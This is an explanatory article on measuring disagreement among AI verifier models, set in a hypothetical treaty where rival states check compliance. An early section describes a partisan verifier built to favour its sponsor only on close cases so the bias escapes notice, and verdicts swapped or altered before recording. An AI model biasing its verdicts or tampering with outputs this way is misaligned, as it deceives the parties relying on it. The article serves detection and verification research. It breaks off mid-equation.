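# Disagreement among machine learning models as a signal of uncertainty, error or tampering

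## What it means when two verifiers disagree

Machine learning models that judge the same case sometimes return different answers. Engineers use this disagreement as a rough gauge of how far to trust an answer, reasoning that when models built for the same task disagree, at least some of them probably handle the case badly. Disagreement also matters in a newer setting, where states would use AI models to check one another's compliance with a treaty and each would have reason to question how the other built its model. In that setting, models can disagree because the case is uncertain, because one made an ordinary error or because someone tampered with one, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which.

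Suppose two states, A and B, have a treaty capping the computing power that either may use to train an AI system. Inspectors compile 320 files of evidence a year, and three AI models read every file. A supplied one model, B supplied another, and a joint team from both states built the third. Each model is a *verifier*, which returns a *verdict* of compliant or not compliant on each file, sometimes with a probability attached. The state that built or supplied a verifier is its *sponsor*. Of the 320 files, 80 concern B's facilities.

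One of those 80 covers a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. Over a year the chips could supply 87.6 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and B's register of declared work accounts for 80 million. B's officials attribute the remainder, about a month for the whole site, to repairs. The power readings show that the site drew more power that month than an idle site should, but less than a training run normally would. B's verifier returns "compliant", while the other two return "violation".

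The file follows a method that Scher and Thiergart (2024) call compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the other side checks the register, and the operator argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Here the argument nearly works, so the verifiers can disagree about it.

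### Four explanations for one dissent

A verdict that differs from the other verifiers' verdicts on the same file is a *dissent*. A's diplomats will notice at once that the dissent of B's verifier suits B, but the file may be ambiguous. A month of middling power use could come from a site under repair with some machines left running, or from a small undeclared training run. Scher and Thiergart expect that sorting chip activity by power consumption will be difficult when a state wants to hide something, so files like this one would probably turn up every year.

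A verifier may also be faulty because of unintended problems with its data, training or maintenance. Perhaps B's engineers trained theirs on too few examples of repair periods. The fault could equally lie with the majority. If A's verifier and the joint team's verifier were trained on the same flawed power readings, their matching verdicts come from the same mistake.

A partisan verifier, by contrast, is built to err in its sponsor's favour. If B's verifier cleared every B facility, A would notice the bias within a year. A careful sponsor would have its verifier judge clear files honestly and favour B only on close ones, where an honest model might have reached the same verdict. A could also have built a verifier that leans towards finding violations by B.

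Finally, the verdict may not have come from the declared model. Somebody could have swapped in a different model, temporarily changed the model's instructions, or altered the output before it was recorded. In that case, the model B declared may be sound, and studying it would not reveal the cause of the disagreement.

These explanations can overlap, and they call for different responses. An ambiguous file needs more evidence, perhaps a visit to the site. A faulty verifier needs repair, and its old verdicts need review. Deliberate bias would be a serious breach of trust, and arguably of the treaty. If someone substituted a verdict, investigators need to examine the computers and people that handled it between the model and the record. A may wreck a treaty that B was keeping if it mistakes a bug for sabotage, and the opposite mistake lets B keep manipulating verdicts on the files that matter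 most.

### Why models trained for the same task differ

A trained model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that nobody sets by hand. Developers start the weights at random values, feed in examples with known answers, measure how far the model's output is from each answer, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds they freeze the weights, and the model then uses them to compute an output for each new file. The weights hold a pattern that fitted the examples, but that pattern may not match the treaty's rules on a new kind of file.

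Two honest teams can end up with different verifiers. Their training data may differ, since A's engineers will know A's data centres best and B's engineers B's. Even with identical data, the teams can get different models, because many settings of the weights fit the same examples about equally well and the random starting point affects which one training reaches. Such models tend to agree on files that resemble their training examples and disagree on others. The verifiers may also differ in design, for instance in the size of the model or how much of a long register it can process at once.

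Two verifiers can also disagree because their instructions differ. Many current models are general language models, and their operators steer them with written instructions that accompany each file. One operator might write "treat unexplained hours as idle unless the evidence points to training", and another might write the reverse. The same model could then clear the data centre under one instruction and condemn it under the other. This would be a disagreement about the burden of proof, though it could easily be mistaken for one about the facts.

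Three terms from machine learning help to sort the innocent causes of disagreement. The first, *aleatoric uncertainty*, is uncertainty in the case itself, which even a perfect model would have. If the power readings fit both explanations equally well, the best possible verifier, given only this file, would put the probability of a violation near one half. If the treaty requires a yes or no answer, tiny differences between verifiers can then produce opposite verdicts. A verifier that computes 52% returns "violation", while one that computes 48% returns "compliant". Adding evidence, such as a month of camera footage, would create a different case that is easier to decide.

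*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, and further training can reduce it. A verifier trained only on air-cooled sites may wrongly flag the power readings of a liquid-cooled site as odd, while a better-trained model would not. Such errors usually come from *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it now meets. Distribution shift is likely in treaty verification because chips and data centres change every year and a state that wants to cheat has reason to make its sites look unfamiliar. Scher and Thiergart count progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over many smaller sites, among the core difficulties of verification. Such a run would be unlike any in the training data of a verifier trained only on runs in single large buildings.

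### What a split proves

If the file on B's data centre has a right answer, even one that nobody can find, then a split proves that at least one verifier is wrong, but not which one. With a two-to-one vote, either B's verifier is wrong or both A's verifier and the joint team's are, and the vote count alone cannot settle which.

Agreement is even weaker evidence than disagreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who disagree cannot both be fully correct, while complete agreement rules out no possible evaluation of them. Experts who agree completely may both be right about everything or wrong about everything.

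A little arithmetic shows how far this goes over a year. Let D be the number of files on which A's and B's verifiers differ, and S the number on which both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the pair errs on each file in D, and both err on each file in S, so their errors add up to

D + 2S.

If two verifiers disagree on 24 of the 320 files, they have made at least 24 errors between them. At least one of them must have made 12 or more, so its accuracy is at most 308 out of 320, or 96.25%. We can work this out without knowing any of the right answers. The 296 files on which they agree give no such bound, because both verifiers could be wrong on any number of them, from 0 to 296. In practice, agreement is some evidence that both are right if they tend to err on different files, but it may be very weak evidence if they tend to make the same errors.

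Corrada-Emmanuel uses this kind of reasoning to build "no-knowledge alarms", which use only tallies of answers and require no knowledge of the subject. One of his examples uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark for language models that grade other models' answers. In each comparison, the grader had to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. The benchmark's makers, voting together, declared ten ties, and the model GPT-4 declared three. Those two tallies cannot both be right, whatever the true number of ties. If it was eight, GPT-4 missed at least five of them and the human vote included at least two false ones. Such an alarm would alert A and B that something is wrong with their verifiers, but it could not single out B's because it treats every verifier alike.

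If a fourth model judged the other three, somebody would then have to judge the fourth. Corrada-Emmanuel describes this regress as an infinite monitoring chain. Consistency checks reduce the problem because logic does not have to be supervised, but they identify only which combinations of errors are possible.

All of this assumes that there is a right answer, and sometimes there is none. In MT-Bench, more than 5,000 human judgements agreed only about 80% of the time, and doctors in different countries differ over the same medical cases. A treaty's wording can create the same problem. If the text caps "training" but leaves unclear whether that covers adapting a finished model with new data, two verifiers may each apply a defensible reading to the same undisputed facts. Their disagreement would then be evidence of ambiguity in the treaty, and testing would not find a faulty model because there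 would be none.

### How close this is to practice

The treaty between A and B is hypothetical, but researchers have worked out much of what such a treaty would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI work, meaning thousands of chips running for months. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and could start with fairly little preparation. The technical methods would probably be open to evasion until research advances, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

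Scher and Thiergart similarly think that most of the methods they survey need years of development before they are ready, though physical inspection can often stand in for missing technology. They also consider an AI system that both sides trust and that could, for example, evaluate a state's models without revealing their secrets. They say this would be very useful but would require favourable developments in AI. The joint team's verifier in the example is an attempt at such a system, and states would plausibly fall back on the other two verifiers if they could not agree to trust it alone.

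Past arms control suggests that they often would not. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a short online research sprint, sorts 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements by who does the inspecting. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspect each other. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body set up by the treaty inspects in 26%, and an existing outside body inspects in 21%. Institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which a state demands when it suspects a violation. A bilateral AI treaty in this tradition would give each state its own verifier. The example differs from the tradition because all three verifiers read all 320 files, so B's verifier also judges B.

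The closest thing to an official proposal for AI verification concerns biological weapons. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." The 1972 convention has no verification regime, and talks on a binding protocol broke down in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the convention's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, welcomed the announcement and said it was pursuing its own pilot.

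According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the US government released no plan and submitted no working paper to the convention's meetings that December. It held a lunchtime side event instead, and the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and perhaps eventually support verification. When an audience member asked how anyone would establish that AI verification works, the speakers sidestepped the question.

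Separately, the convention's own negotiators broadly agreed in February 2026 that a new working group should take up compliance and verification, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported, while the United States pressed to confine verification to the treaty's first two articles. CBW Events' daily reports from August, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), mention AI only in the chair's opening remarks, as a means of designing new viruses, and do not mention an American verification system. The final session opens on 7 December 2026 with five working days to finish the text, and a review conference in 2027 would then have to set up the new group.

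Outside the negotiations, analysts have mostly argued for a smaller role for AI than the speech implied. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) argue in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* that AI can help people judge compliance but cannot replace them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes that AI produce leads for human analysts and that the state concerned have a right of reply. It also warns about the data, because 74 of the 113 states that submitted annual reports kept them restricted. A system trained only on the public reports would have little information about most states and would flag the open ones. Even if its developers intended no bias, a government that published everything and was then flagged could reasonably conclude that the verifier was partisan.

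## How to measure disagreement in a committee of models

When the three verifiers in the treaty between A and B disagree, they can only split two against one. The vote count doesn't show how confident each verifier was. Verifiers that assign probabilities of 52% and 48% to the same conclusion hardly differ, whereas verifiers at 99% and 1% have interpreted the evidence in incompatible ways. Researchers have measured disagreement between models since the early 1990s, at first to decide which cases were worth paying an expert to judge, and several of their measures can also be applied to treaty files.

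### Asking about the case that splits the models

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed a way to choose training examples when correct answers are expensive. Their procedure starts with a few cases that an expert has judged and trains several models on them, each chosen at random from all those that fit the expert's answers. This group of models is called a *committee* or, in most later work, an ensemble. The procedure then goes through unjudged cases until it finds one on which the committee splits evenly. The expert judges that case, and the procedure adds it to the training set and trains a new committee.

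Suppose a verifier must learn the cut-off above which inspectors find a violation, using only the share of a site's possible chip-hours that the register leaves unexplained. (At B's disputed data centre the share is 7.6 million out of 87.6 million, or 8.7%.) Inspectors have ruled a site with 4% unexplained compliant and a site with 20% a violation. Any cut-off between 4% and 20% fits both rulings, so each committee member picks one at random from that range. All the members agree about a site with 2% or 30%, so a ruling there would add no information. They split evenly over a site with 12%. If the inspectors call it a violation, the cut-off lies between 4% and 12%, and if they call it compliant, between 12% and 20%. Either ruling halves the range, which gives one *bit* of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. Ten such rulings, each on a site at the midpoint of the remaining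 range, shrink it from 16 percentage points to less than 0.02.

Sites picked at random do much worse, because most of them soon fall outside the range still open. Seung and colleagues showed that in this game the error falls exponentially with the number of rulings when a committee picks the sites, but only in inverse proportion to that number when they are picked at random.

When a model is just a cut-off on a line, anyone can find the middle of the range of remaining cut-offs without a committee. A committee is a practical substitute when a model has millions of weights and no such midpoint can be found. If a case divides the remaining possible models into shares F and 1 − F, two randomly chosen members disagree on it with probability 2F(1 − F), which is highest when F is one half, so two members are enough to find useful cases. In the cut-off example, if cases are spread evenly over the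 range, labelling one that splits two members yields about 0.84 bits of information on average.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) proved more generally, in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, that a committee of two can achieve this exponential fall in error under certain conditions. The number of expert answers needed then grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes about twice as many answers, whereas randomly chosen cases would require about a hundred times as many.

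The conditions are demanding. Every case must have one right answer, which the expert always gives. Some model in the class under study must match the right rule perfectly, and the class must have a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many cases it can label in every possible way. The cases must come independently from one fixed source, and the learner must know at least roughly how likely each rule was to begin with. Each query must also yield at least some fixed amount of information on average, whatever the earlier answers were. Freund and colleagues proved that this last condition holds for perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and check the sign of the total, when both cases and rules are spread nearly evenly.

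Choosing questions only for the information they give is not enough, as a variation on the cut-off game shows. Suppose there are two kinds of site, each with its own cut-off. A learner that always asks for the most informative ruling might ask about the same kind every time, gaining a full bit from each answer but never improving on the other kind. A committee avoids this because it considers cases as they arrive, and these include both kinds.

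Treaty files break several of these conditions, because some have no certain answer and a cheating state has reason to disguise its sites. A year's files also limit how much a good committee can learn. In the setting of the proof, two members disagree on a random case exactly as often as a single member errs, so verifiers with an error rate of 1% would disagree on about three of the 320 files. Freund and colleagues left noisy answers as an open problem. They suggested using larger committees and more refined definitions of disagreement, and later researchers supplied both.

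### From votes to bits

The crudest refinement is *vote entropy*. Entropy measures, in bits, how unsure a set of probabilities leaves you about an outcome. For a yes-or-no question with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which equals 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.47 at 0.9, about 0.08 at 0.99 and 0 when the answer is certain. Vote entropy puts the share of members voting for each verdict into this formula. A committee of ten that splits five to five scores 1 bit, and one that splits nine to one scores 0.47. With three verifiers the score is 0.92 for any split and 0 for unanimity, so it adds nothing to the tally.

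If the members return probabilities, a better measure takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

mutual information = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ).

Researchers call the uncertainty in the committee's averaged forecast total uncertainty. They usually read the average uncertainty of the individual members as aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between the two, called mutual information, is their usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. If somebody picks a member at random, draws a verdict from that member's probability and reveals only the verdict, mutual information is how much you learn, on average, about which member was picked.

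Two committees of four models each judge whether a file shows a violation. In the first, every member returns a probability of 0.5. In the second, two members return 0.99 and two return 0.01. Both committees average 0.5, so both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Each member of the first committee is also unsure by 1 bit, so the mutual information, which measures disagreement, is 0. Each member of the second is unsure by only 0.08 bits, which leaves about 0.92 bits of disagreement. The table adds a committee whose members fall on both sides of the line between the verdicts, as the verifiers at 52% and 48% did.

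| Members' probabilities of a violation | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | no clear votes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.919 |

Vote entropy gives the last two committees the same score, although the members of one barely disagree. The entropy of the average gives all three the same score, which is a problem if A and B use it to decide which files deserve more work. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that selecting cases by total entropy sends experts to inputs that are merely noisy instead of inputs from which the model could still learn.

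The same number has a second reading, which is often more useful in a dispute. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a member's prediction from the average measures how far that member stands from the committee. For a yes-or-no verdict, with member i at pᵢ and the average at q, it is

Dᵢ = pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / q) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ) / (1 − q)).

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean of these divergences equals the mutual information. It also shows that this measure reduces to vote entropy, the entropy of the vote shares, when every member is certain.

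Suppose A's verifier returns 0.9 for the disputed data centre, the joint team's returns 0.8 and B's returns 0.2, for an average of 0.63. The divergences from that average are 0.27 bits for A's verifier, 0.09 for the joint team's and 0.57 for B's. Their mean, 0.31 bits, is the mutual information. The divergences show which verifier is furthest from the average, but not whether it is wrong, because a flaw shared by the other two would also pull the average away from it.

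### Correcting for a small committee

Three or four members understate the disagreement that a larger committee drawn from the same population would show. Each member helps to set the average, so it stands closer to that average than it would to the average of the whole population. Statisticians know the same effect from the sample variance, where dividing by N − 1 instead of N repairs it. Christensen and colleagues note that no such fixed factor exists for mutual information, and they use a *jackknife* instead. It recomputes the measure N times, leaving out one member each time, and uses the change to estimate the bias:

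corrected value = N × (value for all N) − (N − 1) × (average of the N leave-one-out values).

For the verifiers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the leave-one-out values are 0.28 bits without A's verifier, 0.40 without the joint team's and 0.01 without B's. The corrected value is 0.47 bits, about 50% higher than the raw 0.31. The correction is only approximate, though, and Christensen and colleagues warn that it may fail for small committees whose members are nearly certain. For example, the corrected value for the committee with two members at 0.99 and two at 0.01 is 1.15 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no verdict.

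The correction also assumes that the members are independent draws from one population. Verifiers from A, B and a joint team don't meet this assumption, because each is the only one of its kind. The raw value measures how far these three differ on this file. The correction is useful for comparing committees of different sizes, for example when A trains ten versions of its own verifier and B trains five.

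Such in-house committees miss the uncertainty that comes from the choice of training data if their members differ only in their random seeds. The usual method is to train the same design on the same data several times and change only the seed, which fixes things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) compares this with a method that also reweights the training data at random, to imitate collecting a different sample. On four tasks (everyday photographs in two datasets, skin lesions and news articles), the seeds accounted for the larger part of the measured epistemic uncertainty. The part due to the data was on average between 0.2 and 0.55 times as large as the part due to the seeds. If A's engineers trained ten copies of their verifier on A's data centres, the copies would probably agree too readily about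 B's.

### Committees that answer in text

A verifier built on a language model may return a paragraph instead of a number. It will often return a different paragraph when it reads the same file again, because such models usually pick each word partly at random. Many uncertainty estimates use this variation by collecting several answers to the same question and treating the model as unsure if they differ in meaning. The method fails when a model is confidently wrong, because it then gives the same wrong answer every time.

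Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, added a comparison between models. Their method needs only the answers themselves, not access to the models' workings. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, close to 1 when they mean nearly the same. From these similarities come three quantities:

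- spread within the model = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers;
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and those of the committee;
- spread between models = total uncertainty − spread within the model.

If B's verifier gave answers that were 0.95 similar to one another and 0.60 similar to those of the other verifiers, the spread within the model would be 0.05 and its total uncertainty 0.40. The spread between models would be the difference, 0.35. The verdict would look dependable from the low spread within the model alone, but not after comparison with the other verifiers.

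The main experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, one each from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They answered 100 prompts from each of ten datasets covering question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarising, and a larger model judged whether each answer was correct. To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues gave both methods ten answers per prompt, either ten from one model or two from each of the five. They scored each method by how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

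With all results pooled, total uncertainty scored 0.746, compared with 0.707 for the spread within one model. The gain was larger on some tasks, at 0.15 for questions that require combining facts from several documents, 0.14 for questions within a conversation and 0.13 for translation from German. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the wrong ones, which a check of self-consistency alone would have accepted, showed significantly more spread between models than the right ones. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with the much stronger models of late 2026.

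The spread between models is a poor signal by itself. For Meta's model on arithmetic, it scored 0.35, which means that right answers looked more suspect than wrong ones. Hamidieh and colleagues recommend adding it to the spread within the model, but even the sum can mislead about the strongest model in a committee. Meta's model was the most accurate of the five on the same arithmetic questions, yet the score for its answers fell from 0.73 using only its own consistency to 0.63 when the other models' answers were included. The researchers suspect that less reliable partners can cause such losses. If the joint team's verifier were much better than the other two, its correct verdicts could look doubtful for the same reason.

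The method worked best on questions with one right answer that models phrase alike. It did badly on summaries, where many different texts can be equally good, so models disagree more even when none of them is wrong. Across the datasets, the signal was stronger where the models tended to get the same items right (a correlation of 0.72) and weaker where they had different strengths. The method is therefore better suited to a treaty whose verifiers must return one of two verdicts than to one whose verifiers write free reports.

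### What mutual information leaves out

The strongest objection concerns a committee whose members all return 0.5. Its mutual information is 0, which is usually read to mean that the uncertainty lies in the file and not in the models. Yet the members may all return 0.5 because none of them was trained on sites like this one. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures divergence between predictions rather than ignorance. A prediction of 0.5 can reflect good evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely, or no evidence at all, and averaging the members' entropies makes much more sense in the first case than in the second. Wimmer and colleagues therefore doubt that total uncertainty splits neatly into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. So a low score on an undecided file does not prove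 that the file is ambiguous, and A and B need another way to find out, such as testing the verifiers on similar sites where inspectors know the answer.

A related complaint is that the measure gives low scores when members disagree but none is very confident. If two members give a probability of 0.7 and two give 0.3, they lean in opposite directions, but the committee scores only 0.12 bits.

Christensen and colleagues also found that in small committees, the supposedly separate measures of mutual information and average entropy can't vary independently when the average entropy is low (for three verifiers, below a third of a bit). Three certain verifiers can produce a mutual information of only 0 or 0.92 bits. Any intermediate value requires at least one unsure verifier, which also raises the average entropy. If two verifiers put the chance of a violation at 0 and the third at 1%, the mutual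 information is 0.005 bits and the average entropy is 0.027. Most of the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even though it arises only because one verifier differs slightly from the others. The exact boundary of the possible combinations is proved for two possible verdicts and remains a conjecture for more. In experiments with image classifiers, the share of uncertainty that counted as epistemic fell as the models grew, to about 20% for the largest.

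Gillis and Trappenberg compare the main alternatives. One is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of members. This is very sensitive, but it has no upper limit, so a single verifier that puts almost no probability on a verdict can dominate the score. The score is 3.2 bits for the committee at 0.99 and 0.01, and 5.0 bits at 0.999 and 0.001, though the probabilities have barely changed. Averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each member of a pair with the pair's midpoint, keeps the score between 0 and 1 bit. Gillis and Trappenberg don't claim it is the best measure and leave that question to tests on real data.

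A simpler option is the variance of the members' probabilities. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale et al., 2024) develops a version that treats each possible verdict as its own yes-or-no question. If the treaty allowed a third verdict such as "insufficient evidence", this version would show which verdict the verifiers were split on.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) offers a way to choose. It shows that many of the competing measures follow from one calculation and that the measure you get depends on how you penalise a wrong prediction. A logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident mistakes very heavily, leads to mutual information, while a squared penalty leads to variance. The two measures differ near certainty. Verifiers at 0 and 0.10 have the same variance as verifiers at 0.45 and 0.55, but their mutual information is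 about seven times higher (0.052 bits against 0.007). If a verifier's claim that a violation is impossible would end an inquiry, mutual information seems the right choice. A and B would in effect be negotiating which mistakes they fear most, and they would do better to settle this before the first disputed file than during it.

Alamri and colleagues also show that whether disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty depends on how people use the committee. If the treaty's parties rely on one verifier and don't know which to pick, the disagreement measures their doubt about that choice. If they average all three into a single forecast, the same quantity becomes part of that forecast's uncertainty.

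### Choosing a measure for the verdicts at hand

When three verifiers each cast a single vote, the tally and the name of the dissenter contain all the information. Vote entropy becomes useful with larger committees or more than two verdicts. If the verifiers are language models, it is better to have each one read the file ten times and to use its share of "violation" answers as its probability. Suppose A's verifier returns "violation" ten times out of ten, the joint team's nine times and B's never. The average is 0.63, the same as for the verifiers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, but the mutual information is now 0.79 bits instead of 0.31. Mutual information therefore helps distinguish a firm dissent from a wavering one. The thirty answers still come from only three models, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

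When verifiers report probabilities, mutual information is a reasonable default measure, provided the record also includes the average entropy, each verifier's probability and its divergence from the average. High mutual information means the verifiers gave confident but conflicting probabilities for a file. If mutual information is low and average entropy is high, all the verifiers are unsure, and further evidence or a test on comparable sites is needed to show whether the uncertainty comes from the file or the verifiers. The Jensen–Shannon version is a sound substitute, but the pairwise Kullback–Leibler version is risky wherever a verifier may report 0% or 100%.

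For text, the safest step is to have each verifier end its report with a verdict in a fixed form and to count those verdicts over repeated readings, as above. Similarity scores are better used to compare the verifiers' reasons. Two long reports may get a high similarity score because they describe the same power readings, even if one ends in "compliant" and the other in "violation".

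## What disagreement reveals about errors and unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement helps A and B estimate how often their verifiers are wrong over a year's 320 files, and judge whether the verdict on a particular file is wrong. A method that estimates the yearly error rate well may still be poor at picking out the wrong verdicts. Both tasks become harder when the files describe a kind of site that was absent from the verifiers' training data.

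### From a floor to an estimate

When two verifiers disagree on a file, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 8% of the files, at least one has an error rate of 4% or more. The true error rates are often much higher, because the verifiers can be wrong on the same files. Two verifiers with the same error rate ε can disagree on any share of the files from 0, if they always err together, to 2ε, if they never do. A disagreement rate of 8% is therefore consistent with two verifiers that are each wrong 4% of the time or 40% of the time.

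Experiments have narrowed that range for models of the same design. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of identically designed classifiers on separate random samples of the same data. The two classifiers agreed with each other about as often as each gave the right answer, so their disagreement rate was close to their error rate ε, the middle of the possible range. For example, two classifiers that are each right on half the images in a task with ten possible answers in practice agree on about half of the images. They could agree on far fewer if their errors were unrelated, or on far more if they made similar errors. The pattern held for neural networks on collections of small photographs and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, even when the models were inaccurate.

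Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two models disagree can roughly match their error rate even when both are trained on the same data. They trained networks on the same 10,000 photographs and changed only the random starting weights. The networks were wrong on 33.7% of new photographs, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. When the training data differed as well, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. Across many variations of the design, pairs trained on the same data tended to disagree less often than they were wrong, with error up to 1.3 times as high as disagreement.

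This makes disagreement useful to a developer who has many new cases but no correct answers for them. A could train its verifier twice, run both copies on this year's files and estimate the error rate from how often they disagree, without any inspections.

### Why the estimate works, and when it fails

Suppose A trains its verifier many times, changing only the random seed. For each file, let q be the share of runs that return "violation". Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error, on average over the runs, if the collection of runs is *calibrated*. For a yes-or-no verdict, this means that among files with a given q, a share q really are violations.

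Take the files with the same q. Two runs picked at random disagree on such a file if one returns "violation" and the other "compliant", which has the probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The error rate of a single run can be calculated the same way. A share q of the files are violations, and the run misses each of them with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are compliant, and the run wrongly flags each with probability q. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, the same as the rate at which two runs disagree. Since the two rates match at every value of q, they match over all the files together. They match because, under calibration, the truth is distributed like the verdict of one more training run.

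The table shows what happens to 100 files with q = 0.9 when the calibration is right and when it isn't.

| Files that really are violations | Files on which two runs disagree | Files on which one run is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (calibrated) | 18 | 18 |
| 70 (overconfident) | 18 | 34 |
| 100 (underconfident) | 18 | 10 |

The disagreement is 18 in every row because it depends only on the runs. If the runs are overconfident, as in the second row, their disagreement understates the error by almost half.

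The calibrated row also shows two limits that hold even under ideal conditions. First, the estimate is for a single run, not for a committee that votes. A majority vote returns "violation" on all 100 files and is wrong on 10 of them, not the estimated 18. Second, the estimate doesn't apply to individual files. The chance of disagreement is 18% on every file, but a run has a 10% chance of error on each of the 90 violations and a 90% chance on each of the 10 compliant files. Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement matched accuracy only on average, not image by image.

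Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument made by Jiang and colleagues is circular in practice. To know whether the committee is calibrated on new cases, you need the right answers for those cases, and if you had them, you could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this and added a caveat to their paper. Kirsch and Gal also showed that the disagreement rate equals the error rate that the committee's own probabilities predict. In their experiments, calibration got worse as the members disagreed more, even on familiar data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when people would most want to use it.

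The proof concerns the average over many training runs, yet a single pair of networks usually gives a good estimate. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, helps to explain why. He trained the same network 60,000 times and found that the runs differed very little in their true accuracy. Their test scores varied almost entirely because the test set was finite, and the runs that did best on one half of it did almost no better than average on the other half. So it hardly matters which two copies A compares on files like those in the training data. The choice does matter when the test data differ from the training data, because Jordan found that the runs then differ in true accuracy.

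None of this work explains when separately trained models will agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes this gap and looks for conditions under which ordinary training produces models that agree.

### Estimating errors on a new kind of case

The theorem applies even to new cases that don't resemble the training data, as long as the committee stays calibrated on them, which it sometimes does. Jiang and colleagues trained networks to recognise seven kinds of object in one of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the other three. For networks that had first learned from a large general collection of images, disagreement stayed close to the error rate in all but three pairings of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. Without the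 right answers, no one could have known in advance which pairings would fail.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, proposed a method that gives some warning of its own failure. It builds on an earlier finding that, for many kinds of distribution shift, a model's accuracy on familiar cases predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. If you plot one against the other for many models, the points fall on a line. Drawing that line requires right answers for the unfamiliar cases. Baek and colleagues discovered that if you plot how often *pairs* of neural networks agree on familiar and on unfamiliar cases, those points fall on nearly the same line, and agreement requires no right answers. In the treaty, A could apply the method as follows:

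1. Train at least three versions of its verifier (ten versions give 45 pairs), and measure the accuracy of each on old files that inspectors have settled.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the old files and on the new ones.
3. Plot the pairs and check whether they fall on a line. If they don't, the method gives no reliable estimate.
4. If they do, use that line to convert each version's accuracy on old files into an estimate for new ones.

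The line is straight on a *probit* scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, its equation is

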